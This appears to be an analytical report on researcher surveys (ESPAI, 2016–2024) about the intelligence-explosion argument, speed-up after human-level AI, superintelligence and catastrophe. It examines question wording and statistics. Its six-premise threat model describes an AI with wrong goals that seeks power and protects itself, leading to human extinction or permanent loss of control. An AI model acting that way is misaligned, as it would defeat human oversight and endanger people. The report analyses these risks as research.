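# How surveyed machine learning researchers rate the intelligence-explosion argument, rapid progress and AI catastrophe

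## The argument and the surveys that put it to researchers

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes much faster within a short time. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and then "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The argument depends on this step repeating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a first AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on, whether each system rewrites its own files or builds a new successor. Many writers now call this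 recursive self-improvement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the rise from human-level intelligence to far beyond it the "takeoff," asked how long it might last, and argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue goals that are disastrous for people. This last point matters because the intelligence-explosion argument by itself is only about how fast AI would improve.

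For decades all of this was speculation. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that recent gains in programming, mathematics and research have made recursive self-improvement plausible and that AI companies are starting to pursue it, though nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. Without such a framework, people on all sides of the debate have leaned on expert opinion, and above all on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, by writing to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. (Conitzer's own name is on the list of participants thanked at the end of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).)

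### The argument in six premises

The classical argument that an explosion would be dangerous has roughly six premises.

1. **Human-level AI arrives.** Machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. **AI takes over research.** Machines do nearly all research and development, AI research included.
3. **Progress speeds up sharply.** The feedback loop makes technology advance something like ten times faster.
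4. **AI soon far exceeds humans.** Within a short time of reaching human level, machines are vastly better than people at every profession.
5. **Its goals are wrong and it seeks power.** People fail to specify what they really want, and a capable system gathers resources and protects itself because both help it with almost any task.
6. **The result is catastrophic.** Humanity dies out, or loses control of its future for good.

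AI Impacts asked separate questions relevant to each premise and never showed any respondent the whole chain. Some respondents estimated when human-level AI would be feasible (premise 1), and some estimated when machines could do the job of an AI researcher (premise 2). In the argument question, which covers the step from premise 2 to premise 3, respondents rated how likely it is to be "broadly correct" that, once AI does nearly all research and development, progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Two further questions dealt with the period after human-level AI. The speed-up question was about a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of technological improvement (premise 3), and the superintelligence question was about AI vastly better than humans at all professions (premise 4). For premise 5, respondents read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on machines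 that deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want." For premise 6, they gave probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

Researchers can accept some of these premises without accepting the others. Someone who expects a tenfold speed-up but also expects the machines to do as they are told would accept premises 1 to 4 but not the later ones. It is also possible to dismiss an explosion as fantasy and still fear a slow catastrophe. The broadest of the extinction questions asks about "future AI advances" in general, so a respondent worried about engineered viruses and one worried about a runaway machine may well give the same number. A high answer on premise 6 therefore doesn't show that a respondent accepts premises 1 to 5.

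Premises 1 and 2 also overlap, because machines that can do every task can do research. Premise 2 adds the possibility that machines automate AI research before they can do some other tasks, such as folding laundry. The loop could then start well before human-level AI in the full sense.

### Human-level AI, medians and conditional probabilities

The surveys call human-level AI high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Since 2016, they have defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption." HLMI could therefore arrive while nearly everyone still has a job. When forecasting its date, respondents also assumed that human science would continue without major disruption.

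This is a high bar because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires the machine to be cheaper as well as better. A system that proves hard theorems but cannot wire a house would not meet it. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organizers explain that they changed the definition partly because they feared that people in earlier surveys had pictured something much weaker. They also asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

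Most results from these surveys are medians, but some are means, and the two can differ widely. If five people put the chance of an event at 0, 2, 5, 10 and 58 percent, the median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean, or average, is 15 percent, mostly because of the fifth person's answer. If that person had said 11 percent instead, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would be below 6. The median is a good guide to the typical respondent's view, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are.

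Many of the answers are also conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The speed-up and superintelligence questions both open by telling the respondent to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. To get from such an answer to an unconditional forecast, one has to multiply:

P(HLMI and speed-up) = P(HLMI) × P(speed-up, given HLMI)

If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that HLMI will ever arrive, and a 60 percent chance of a speed-up if it does, their estimates imply a 30 percent chance of both.

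Multiplying the published medians for all six premises would not give the field's estimate of disaster. The medians can't be combined this way because respondents to the speed-up question assumed HLMI, while those who got the extinction questions assumed nothing. The product of several medians also generally differs from the median of the products, even when the same people answer every question, and in this case different questions went to different people.

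### The waves

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its main results. They contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine learning conferences. Most new research in this field appears at conferences rather than in journals. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences. For 2023, AI Impacts added ICLR, a third leading conference; AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics; and a journal, JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on both later surveys.

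Zhang and a different group of colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and a companion paper on forecasts. The table includes it because writers often cite it alongside the others, but it is not an ESPAI wave.

| Year | Venues | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
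| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | "top AI venues" | tens of thousands | 1,580 | – |

In 2022 the organizers wrote to only about half of the eligible authors because they had split the pool at random with a team running a different survey. The 15 percent response rate for 2023 is a share of the working addresses, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. The number of respondents rose fourfold between 2022 and 2023, and the mix of respondents changed. This change seems not to have spoiled comparisons between the two years, since the 58 percent of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same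 answers as the whole group.

The series is useful because its questions have hardly changed. In 2016, one version of the HLMI question had respondents give the chance of its arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a mistake for 50, but the organizers kept it in later waves so that the answers would stay comparable. They have also added questions over time, and those specifically about human extinction date only from 2022. The closest 2016 question is about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example.

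Zhang's 2019 survey breaks this continuity. Her team changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data is therefore not directly comparable with 2016 or 2022. This matters because apparently small differences in wording have moved ESPAI forecasts by decades. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent again in 2022. The dip may reflect a change in researchers' views or only a change in the question, and it is impossible to tell which from the medians alone.

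### Who answered which question

Far fewer than the full 2,778 researchers answered most questions in the 2023 survey, though news reports tend to attach that figure to every finding. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed each respondent a random part of a much larger questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods that Grace wrote in 2025, most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents.

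The intelligence-explosion questions were among those given to only some respondents. In 2023, 299 people answered the argument question, 298 the speed-up question and 282 the superintelligence question. Nobody received more than one of the three, so 879 people answered in all. The question on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run was meant to go to everyone, and 2,704 people answered it.

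Small numbers of this kind do not bias a result. Chance decided who saw what, so the 299 are a fair sample of the 2,778 (whether the 2,778 are a fair sample of the field is a separate problem, one of non-response). The cost is precision. When about half of a random sample of *n* people give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

or about 6 percentage points for 299 people, against 2 points for 2,778. The earlier waves were smaller still. In 2022 the two extinction questions had 149 and 162 answers, for a margin of around 8 points. If the share of respondents who call the explosion argument likely moves by five or six points from one wave to the next, then, chance is a sufficient explanation.

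No one in the 2023 survey answered more than one of the explosion questions, so the data cannot show whether the people who doubted the argument also doubted the speed-up. In the 2016 survey, some respondents received two of the questions, and AI Impacts published correlations between their answers.

The assignment of questions was random, with two exceptions. First, each person kept the same framing throughout to avoid confusion. In every wave, half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years framing) and half gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing). Second, people in the 2022 survey who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 got the same randomly assigned questions as before, so that the organizers could follow them over time.

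### The 2024 wave

On July 30, 2025, Grace wrote that the results of the fourth wave "should be out soon," in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). On October 31, AI Impacts was still saying they were on their way. It has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summing up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." AI Impacts lists no later wave.

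Like its predecessors, the 2024 survey went to researchers who had published at top AI venues, and it asked almost entirely the same questions about the pace of progress and the nature and effects of advanced AI. A new link let people who did not want to take part say why, and twelve did. AI Impacts calls the survey, which had 1,580 responses, the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time," but this seems inconsistent with the 2,778 responses to its own survey a year earlier. The response rate probably fell too. Grace puts the number of people who could have used the link in the tens of thousands. If that means 20,000 or more, the response rate was at most 8 percent, about half the 2023 rate.

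## Answers on whether the intelligence-explosion argument is correct

Researchers judged the intelligence-explosion argument itself in only one question in the series. AI Impacts attributed the argument only to "some people." It holds that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development," better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In under five years, this feedback loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster." Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five answers, from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)."

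The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question combines a demanding condition and a very strong claim with two phrases that soften them, so it is harder to say exactly what respondents were judging.

### The condition, the claim and the softening phrases

The condition covers all research and development, so AI would have to do most of the work on drugs, batteries and bridges as well as on new AI systems. It also requires AI to actually do this work, whereas HLMI exists as soon as machines could do every task, whether or not anyone uses them. Either condition could therefore be met without the other. AI might do nearly all research before any machine can cut hair, and HLMI might exist while laboratories still employ mostly people. Respondents did not have to say how likely the condition was or when AI might meet it.

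The claim is that progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. To rise tenfold in exactly five years, the pace of progress would have to grow by

10^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.58

or 58 percent a year, which means doubling about every 18 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an idea of what a tenfold pace would be like by squeezing the century after 1925 into ten years. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and people walk on the moon in 1929. But technological progress has no agreed unit, so each respondent had to decide what "an order of magnitude faster" would amount to.

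The word "could" makes the claim much weaker. Taken literally, the claim is true for anyone who thinks the feedback loop has any chance of producing a tenfold speed-up, even one in ten. The speed-up question has firmer wording, since it is about the probability that the rate of improvement "will dramatically increase."

The phrase "broadly correct" makes the question even less precise. Two respondents who both expect progress to become five times faster over eight years might answer differently, one agreeing because the argument has the right general shape and the other disagreeing because they consider its numbers essential and wrong. It is also unclear whether respondents were rating the reasoning or the conclusion, and people often find an argument sensible without believing its conclusion.

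### Skeptics who agree and believers who disagree

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will ever do nearly all research and development. If it does, she thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a tenfold speed-up within five years. Her probability of an explosion by this route is

0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent, which makes her a skeptic by any standard. Yet she may see no flaw in the reasoning. The loop makes sense to her and it could have the effect described, so she answers "likely." Her doubts are about whether the condition will ever hold and how strong the loop would be. The condition removes the first doubt from the question and "could" removes most of the second.

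A researcher who expects slower acceleration can end up at the other end of the scale. He may be sure that AI will take over research and that progress will eventually be ten times faster, but think it will take 15 years to get there because clinical trials, factories and large experiments are slow. He expects the world to change far more than the skeptic does, but if he takes the five-year limit seriously, he answers "unlikely."

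*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much can depend on that limit. Its central forecast is that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Take the slow end of this forecast, exactly 100 years of progress in ten, and suppose that the pace starts at today's level and grows by the same percentage every year. It then has to grow by about 44 percent a year. After five years progress is only about six times faster than today, and it passes the tenfold mark in the seventh year. A person could therefore expect a century of progress in a decade and still reject the argument as AI Impacts worded it. (The paper itself treats much faster acceleration as a serious possibility.)

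The same paper gives a roughly even chance that AI improving its own software would lead to accelerating progress. But it predicts very fast technological progress even without such a feedback loop, because companies would keep adding computing power and could run a growing number of AI researchers. Someone with this view might accept the tenfold speed-up and still doubt that "this feedback loop" would cause it.

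AI Impacts tested its questions by having people say aloud what they thought the questions meant while taking the survey. This should have caught the worst misunderstandings, but it can't show how each respondent interpreted the questions, so two people who gave the same answer may have held very different views.

### The answers in three waves

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
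| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Total below "about even" | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Total above "about even" | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Median answer | About even | About even | About even |
| Mean from band midpoints | 44% | 45% | 44% |

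The numbers of answers come from the January 2024 preprint of Grace and colleagues' paper. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports 26 percent for "quite unlikely" and 21 percent for "about even," which differ slightly from the percentages AI Impacts published later. With 232 respondents, reclassifying one answer is enough to produce both differences.

Fewer people answered this question in 2023 than in 2022, although the 2023 survey was by far the largest. In 2022, the three intelligence-explosion questions received 1,096 answers from at most 738 people, so many respondents must have answered at least two. Refusals can't have mattered much in 2023, because at least 90 percent of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it.

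In 2023, researchers divided almost evenly among the four lowest answers, which each drew between 20 and 24 percent, while only 9 percent chose "quite likely." Most respondents probably read the "could" in the argument as something closer to "would." If most had read it literally, everyone who thought a tenfold speed-up possible should have found the argument very likely to be correct, and "quite likely" should have been a common answer. It was the least common in every wave. A minority who did read "could" literally may still have pushed the results up.

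Because the answers were spread evenly, "about even" describes the middle of the field but not the view of most respondents. In 2023, fewer than one in four chose it, while 32 percent chose one of the two extreme answers.

### What the median, the totals and the mean show

The label "about even" makes the median answer sound slightly more favorable to the argument than it is. In 2023, 47 percent of answers fell in the two lowest bands, so the median was just inside "about even." In 2016 the share was 49 percent, or exactly 50 percent by the original paper's figures, which puts the median on the border with "unlikely." If answers were spread evenly across the "about even" band, the median probability would be about 41 percent in 2016, 44 percent in 2022 and 43 percent in 2023.

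This lean is clearer in the totals on either side of the middle band. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents found the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, while 29 percent found it likely or quite likely.

A mean requires a guess at what people within each band had in mind. The simplest guess is the midpoint of the band, which for 2023 gives

0.23 × 10 + 0.24 × 30.5 + 0.24 × 50.5 + 0.20 × 70.5 + 0.09 × 90.5 ≈ 44

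The same method gives means of 44 percent for 2016 and 45 percent for 2022. Because respondents chose bands rather than exact percentages, the 2023 mean could be anywhere from 34 percent, if every respondent was at the bottom of the chosen band, to 54 percent, if every respondent was at the top. The true mean is probably near the middle of that range, but the answers are too coarse to determine whether it was 40 or 48 percent.

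### Sampling error and changes between waves

In 2023, 47 percent of respondents (with a 95 percent margin of error of 5.7 points) rated the argument's chance of being correct below "about even," and 29 percent (with a margin of 5.1) rated it above. The 18-point gap has a margin of about 10 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the lean toward "unlikely." The earlier waves leaned the same way, by 20 points in 2016 (with a margin of 11) and 13 points in 2022 (with a margin of 9).

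The median band is less certain. If AI Impacts had put the question to all of its 2023 respondents, the share answering below "about even" could have been anywhere from about 41 to 53 percent, and a share above 50 percent would have made the median answer "unlikely." In 2016 and 2022, too, a slightly different draw of respondents could have moved the median down a band, so the same median in all three waves is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

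Most of the changes between waves are small enough to be due to chance. The mean moved by about one point each time, with a margin of error of roughly four. The share above "about even" rose by 4 points between 2016 and 2022, with a margin of 7.5, and then fell by 4 points.

The surveys give only weak evidence of a lasting change of opinion. The share answering "likely" rose from 17 to 26 percent between 2016 and 2022, more than the 6.5 points that chance would normally allow, but fell back to 20 percent by 2023. "Quite likely" fell from 12 to 7 percent between 2016 and 2022, which is right at the limit of what chance would allow. Taken alone, the changes up to 2022 suggest that supporters of the argument became more numerous and less certain. But five answers and three pairs of waves make 15 such comparisons, and at least one would probably look significant by luck. A chi-squared test, which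 checks whether several distributions differ by more than chance would produce, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for all three waves together, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Respondents did not become more convinced of the explosion argument between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, even though the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. These results are consistent because the argument begins with AI already doing nearly all research. A researcher can expect that day to come much sooner without changing her mind about what would happen after it.

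### The 53 percent and the mislabeled chart

In 2023, 53 percent of respondents chose one of the top three answers, which together cover probabilities of 41 percent and up. That total includes people who would have said 41 or 45 percent if AI Impacts had asked them for a number, so it doesn't show that most AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50 percent likely.

The answers show only that between 29 and 53 percent of respondents put the probability at 50 percent or more. If the answers in the middle band were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 41 to 60, the figure is about 42 percent. If most respondents in that band meant exactly 50, as the words "about even" suggest, it is close to 53 percent, but many in that apparent majority then thought the argument as likely to be wrong as right.

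AI Impacts avoided this mistake when it described the matching totals for 2022 and 2016 (54 and 51 percent) as the share giving a probability above 40 percent. An equally accurate headline for 2023 would be that 71 percent of respondents rated the argument no more than 60 percent likely. The word "most" is also uncertain, because with 299 answers, 53 percent has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the true share could be below half. A headline about the chance of an explosion also leaves out the condition. Respondents rated an argument about what could follow if AI did nearly all research, so the skeptic with her 1.5 percent could be among the 53 percent.

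A bar chart in the appendix to the journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper may add to the confusion because it pairs the answers with the wrong percentages. It labels "quite likely" as 0–20% and "quite unlikely" as 81–100%. The questionnaire paired them the other way round, and the words are the better guide. A reader who trusted the chart's percentages would conclude that 47 percent of the 2023 respondents rated the argument above 60 percent, when only 29 percent did, and would estimate a mean of 57 percent instead of 44.

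In the chart's caption, Grace and colleagues describe respondents as judging whether progress becomes more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved." The argument question does not mention HLMI. Its condition is that AI does nearly all research and development, and its claim is about what "could" happen, where the caption has "becomes." The caption's claim is therefore stronger than the one respondents rated. The 2024 preprint has the same caption. The organizers may well have thought of the question as one about the period after HLMI, and some respondents probably did too, since in 2016 the questions on when HLMI would arrive came earlier in the survey, but nothing in the question's wording told respondents to assume HLMI had been achieved.

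### Whether the median respondent expected an explosion

Grace and colleagues conclude from answers to the three explosion questions that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility "substantial credence."

The part about credence is well supported, since even the bottom of the median band is 41 percent, which is high for such a dramatic claim. But respondents were rating a conditional argument, so their answers are weak evidence of how likely they thought an explosion was overall.

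The argument question gives less support to the summary's claim that the median participant does not expect an explosion. Someone who answers "about even" expects neither an explosion nor its absence, and an estimated median of 43 percent is only slightly below even. The other two questions support the claim more strongly, with medians for the first two years after HLMI of 20 percent for a tenfold speed-up and 10 percent for machines vastly better than people. Over thirty years, the median for the speed-up was 80 percent. The summary is therefore fair if "explosion" means something sudden, but misleading if it also covers a tenfold speed-up that takes decades. The "median participant" is also a composite, because in 2023 three separate groups answered the three questions.

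*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* went further in describing the 2016 results, calling explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable." That description is based only on the two-year medians. The answers to the argument question appear only in a supplementary table, which shows that about half of respondents gave the argument a probability above 40 percent. The later summary is better because it takes these answers into account.

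Outside the surveys, people sometimes describe researchers as much more confident in the argument. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), a skeptical essay on recursive self-improvement, refers to "a widespread belief" in a fast takeoff among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. The 29 percent who found the argument likely in 2023 are enough to justify "widespread" if it means many researchers, but the 2023 answers count against it if it means most. Those answers are also three years old, and AI now does far more of the work of building AI than it did then.

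### Newer versions of the argument

Recent statements of the argument still use "could" but differ in other respects. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion. GovAI's briefing for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also states that automation "could" compress years of AI progress into months or less. It argues that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, while parallel copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions, and that these copies would then help build better successors.

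Both the condition and the claim are narrower here than in the argument question, because AI has to take over only AI research, and only AI has to advance faster. This difference could easily change a respondent's answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that abundant AI labor will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A researcher who agrees might find GovAI's version likely and AI Impacts' version unlikely. Famous scientists' signatures under the newer version therefore don't show that the field now accepts the older one, and signing a statement that something "could" happen doesn't commit anyone to a probability.

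Newer surveys on related subjects don't settle the question either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it while giving the explosion argument only a 20 percent chance of being correct, because a one-in-five chance of something so disruptive is reason enough for caution.

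Other researchers have asked for forecasts instead of opinions on the argument. METR (2025), an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For several hypothetical conditions, the participants predicted how much progress would accelerate and how this would affect society. Eighteen people are too few to represent any field, but the format avoids the terms "could" and "broadly correct." The institute has since used a similar approach with a larger standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panelists' forecasts of how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading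 AI companies. Researchers can later check such forecasts against events, which is much harder to do with a judgment that an argument is broadly correct.

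## How fast researchers expect progress after human-level AI

For the years after HLMI, AI Impacts had respondents write in percentages instead of picking one of five bands. The speed-up question was whether machine intelligence will make the world's technology improve dramatically faster ("e.g. by a factor of ten"). The superintelligence question was whether there will be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions," which AI Impacts explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper." For each, respondents gave one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

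| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tenfold speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The 2023 medians are based on 298 answers for the speed-up and 282 for superintelligence. They have hardly changed since 2016, probably in part because people who write in a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. A median can therefore stay at 20% while opinion shifts, or jump from 50% to 60% when only a few answers change.

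Individual answers varied widely. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the middle half of respondents' estimates ran from 5 to 50 percent for a tenfold speed-up within two years and from 1 to 25 percent for superintelligence in the same period.

### The poll of 2012–13

The superintelligence question is based on an older poll. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. AI Impacts modeled its main question about the date of HLMI on the same poll. It also used the poll's two periods for the speed-up question, which has no counterpart in the poll.

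| Group | Responses (rate) | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
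| All | 170 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 75 percent is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members want to build human-level machines, gave 42 percent of the responses and raised the overall median. The most-cited authors are the group most like the researchers AI Impacts later surveyed, and their 30-year median of 50 percent is the same as the ESPAI median for 2016. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the group had 29 people, but it suggests that the apparent fall from 75 percent in the poll to 50 percent in 2016 came at least partly from asking different people.

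Across the whole sample, the mean probability of superintelligence was 19 percent within two years of HLMI and 62 percent within thirty. A minority with high answers pulled the two-year mean above its median, and a minority with low answers pulled the thirty-year mean below its median. Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fairly describes the artificial general intelligence group, but the most-cited authors gave even odds of superintelligence in that time.

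Müller and Bostrom also defined HLMI less strictly, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while the ESPAI definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The ESPAI question sets a higher bar for superintelligence too, with "all professions" instead of most. The median answer for two years was 10 percent in both surveys, but that doesn't mean the two groups expected the same thing.

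The poll had an obvious selection problem. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire." To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three is a very small sample, and the published comparison covers only the date of HLMI, not what would follow.

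### From two years to thirty

Taken together, the ESPAI medians of 20 and 80 percent imply that a speed-up is likeliest soon after HLMI. Suppose that the chance of a speed-up is the same every year, as long as it has not yet happened. Call this yearly chance *p*. Then

(1 − *p*)² = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 0.106

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 1 − 0.80¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

If the yearly chance stayed constant, a person who gives 20 percent for two years should give about 96 percent for thirty years, not 80. An answer of 80 percent implies that the yearly chance falls from about 11 percent in the first two years to an average of about 5 percent over the next 28.

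Someone who is unsure what might hold progress back can reasonably think the chance of a speed-up falls from year to year. If machines could do all research cheaply and technology were still advancing at its old pace ten years later, slow experiments or regulation would probably be the reason, and would probably still hold progress back in the eleventh year. For example, a researcher might think there is a 19 percent chance that the speed-up never comes and, if it is going to come, a steady 13 percent chance each year that it arrives. She would answer 20 percent for within two years and 80 percent for within thirty.

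The argument question is about a period of under five years, for which the speed-up question has no answer. One way to estimate it is to draw a curve through the two medians. The Weibull distribution, a standard formula for waiting times, allows the yearly chance to rise or fall over time:

P(speed-up within *t* years) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

The curve passes through both medians when *k* is about 0.73 and *λ* is about 15.6 years. It gives a 35 percent chance of a speed-up within five years of HLMI and a 50 percent chance within nine and a half years. The same method applied to the 2023 medians for superintelligence gives a 20 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance within about 21 years.

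These figures depend on the choice of curve. A curve that allows for the possibility that the speed-up never comes gives a five-year chance of 41 percent, and a straight line between the medians gives 26 percent. Without any assumption about the curve, the five-year chance could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

The 35 percent estimate is a little lower than the median answer to the argument question, which was just inside the 41–60 percent band. The different conditions could explain this. The argument starts with AI already doing nearly all research, while the estimate covers the five years after HLMI, and companies, universities and regulators might take years to hand the work over. The softer "could" in the argument may also have raised its ratings. The wording "e.g. by a factor of ten" has the opposite effect, since it lets a respondent count a fivefold rise as dramatic, while the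 argument specifies more than an order of magnitude. The two results are compatible, but they estimate different probabilities.

The curve also doesn't describe any actual respondent, because the median answers for two years and thirty years can come from different people. If five researchers gave two-year and thirty-year chances of 5 and 95 percent, 10 and 80, 20 and 60, 40 and 85, and 60 and 70, the medians would be 20 and 80, a pair that nobody gave. Fitting a separate Weibull curve to each researcher's answers gives a median chance of 30 percent at five years, compared with 35 percent from the curve through the medians. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could do this for the real respondents and get a better estimate.

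### Why a speed-up seems likelier than superintelligence

In all three waves, researchers rated a tenfold speed-up likelier than vastly superhuman AI, over both periods. This is puzzling, because three years of progress at ten times the normal pace would amount to three decades of progress, presumably in AI as well as in everything else. If one person held all of the 2023 medians, at least

80 − 60 = 20

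percentage points of her probability would have to be on futures in which technology speeds up tenfold within thirty years of HLMI and yet no machine becomes vastly better than people at all professions. In 2023, nobody had to reconcile the two answers, since different people gave them.

One possible explanation is that HLMI could run as millions of copies. By definition it can do research better and more cheaply than people, so those copies might speed up technology greatly even if none is vastly better than a good scientist. The word "all" probably matters as well. Huge advances in a few fields could be enough to raise the global rate of improvement, but the question's definition of superintelligence isn't met unless machines are vastly better than people at every profession. Some jobs also leave little room for vast superiority. A machine might drive a school bus more safely than a careful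 human driver, but it would be strange to call it vastly more capable at the job.

That last difficulty disappears if the machine can qualify by being "vastly cheaper," but this phrase causes a problem of its own. HLMI already does every task more cheaply than people do, so a further fall in price would be enough to produce "superintelligence" with no gain in ability. Elsewhere in the 2016 survey, AI Impacts told some respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years. At that rate the cost falls by a factor of only 1.8 in two years, but over thirty years it falls by

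20³ = 8,000

If the trend in hardware continued, a machine that starts out slightly cheaper than a human worker would end up costing less than a thousandth as much. Robot bodies, materials and energy would not become cheaper nearly as fast, and the hardware trend might not last. Still, a respondent who took "vastly cheaper" literally and expected even a modest version of the trend to continue should have given a very high probability for thirty years.

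The medians of 50 and 60 percent suggest that most respondents pictured vastly more capable machines and paid little attention to cost. If so, the answers are mostly about ability, the subject of the explosion argument's fourth premise. Any respondents who did consider lower cost will have raised the figures, so the median for vastly more capable machines alone may be somewhat below 60 percent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

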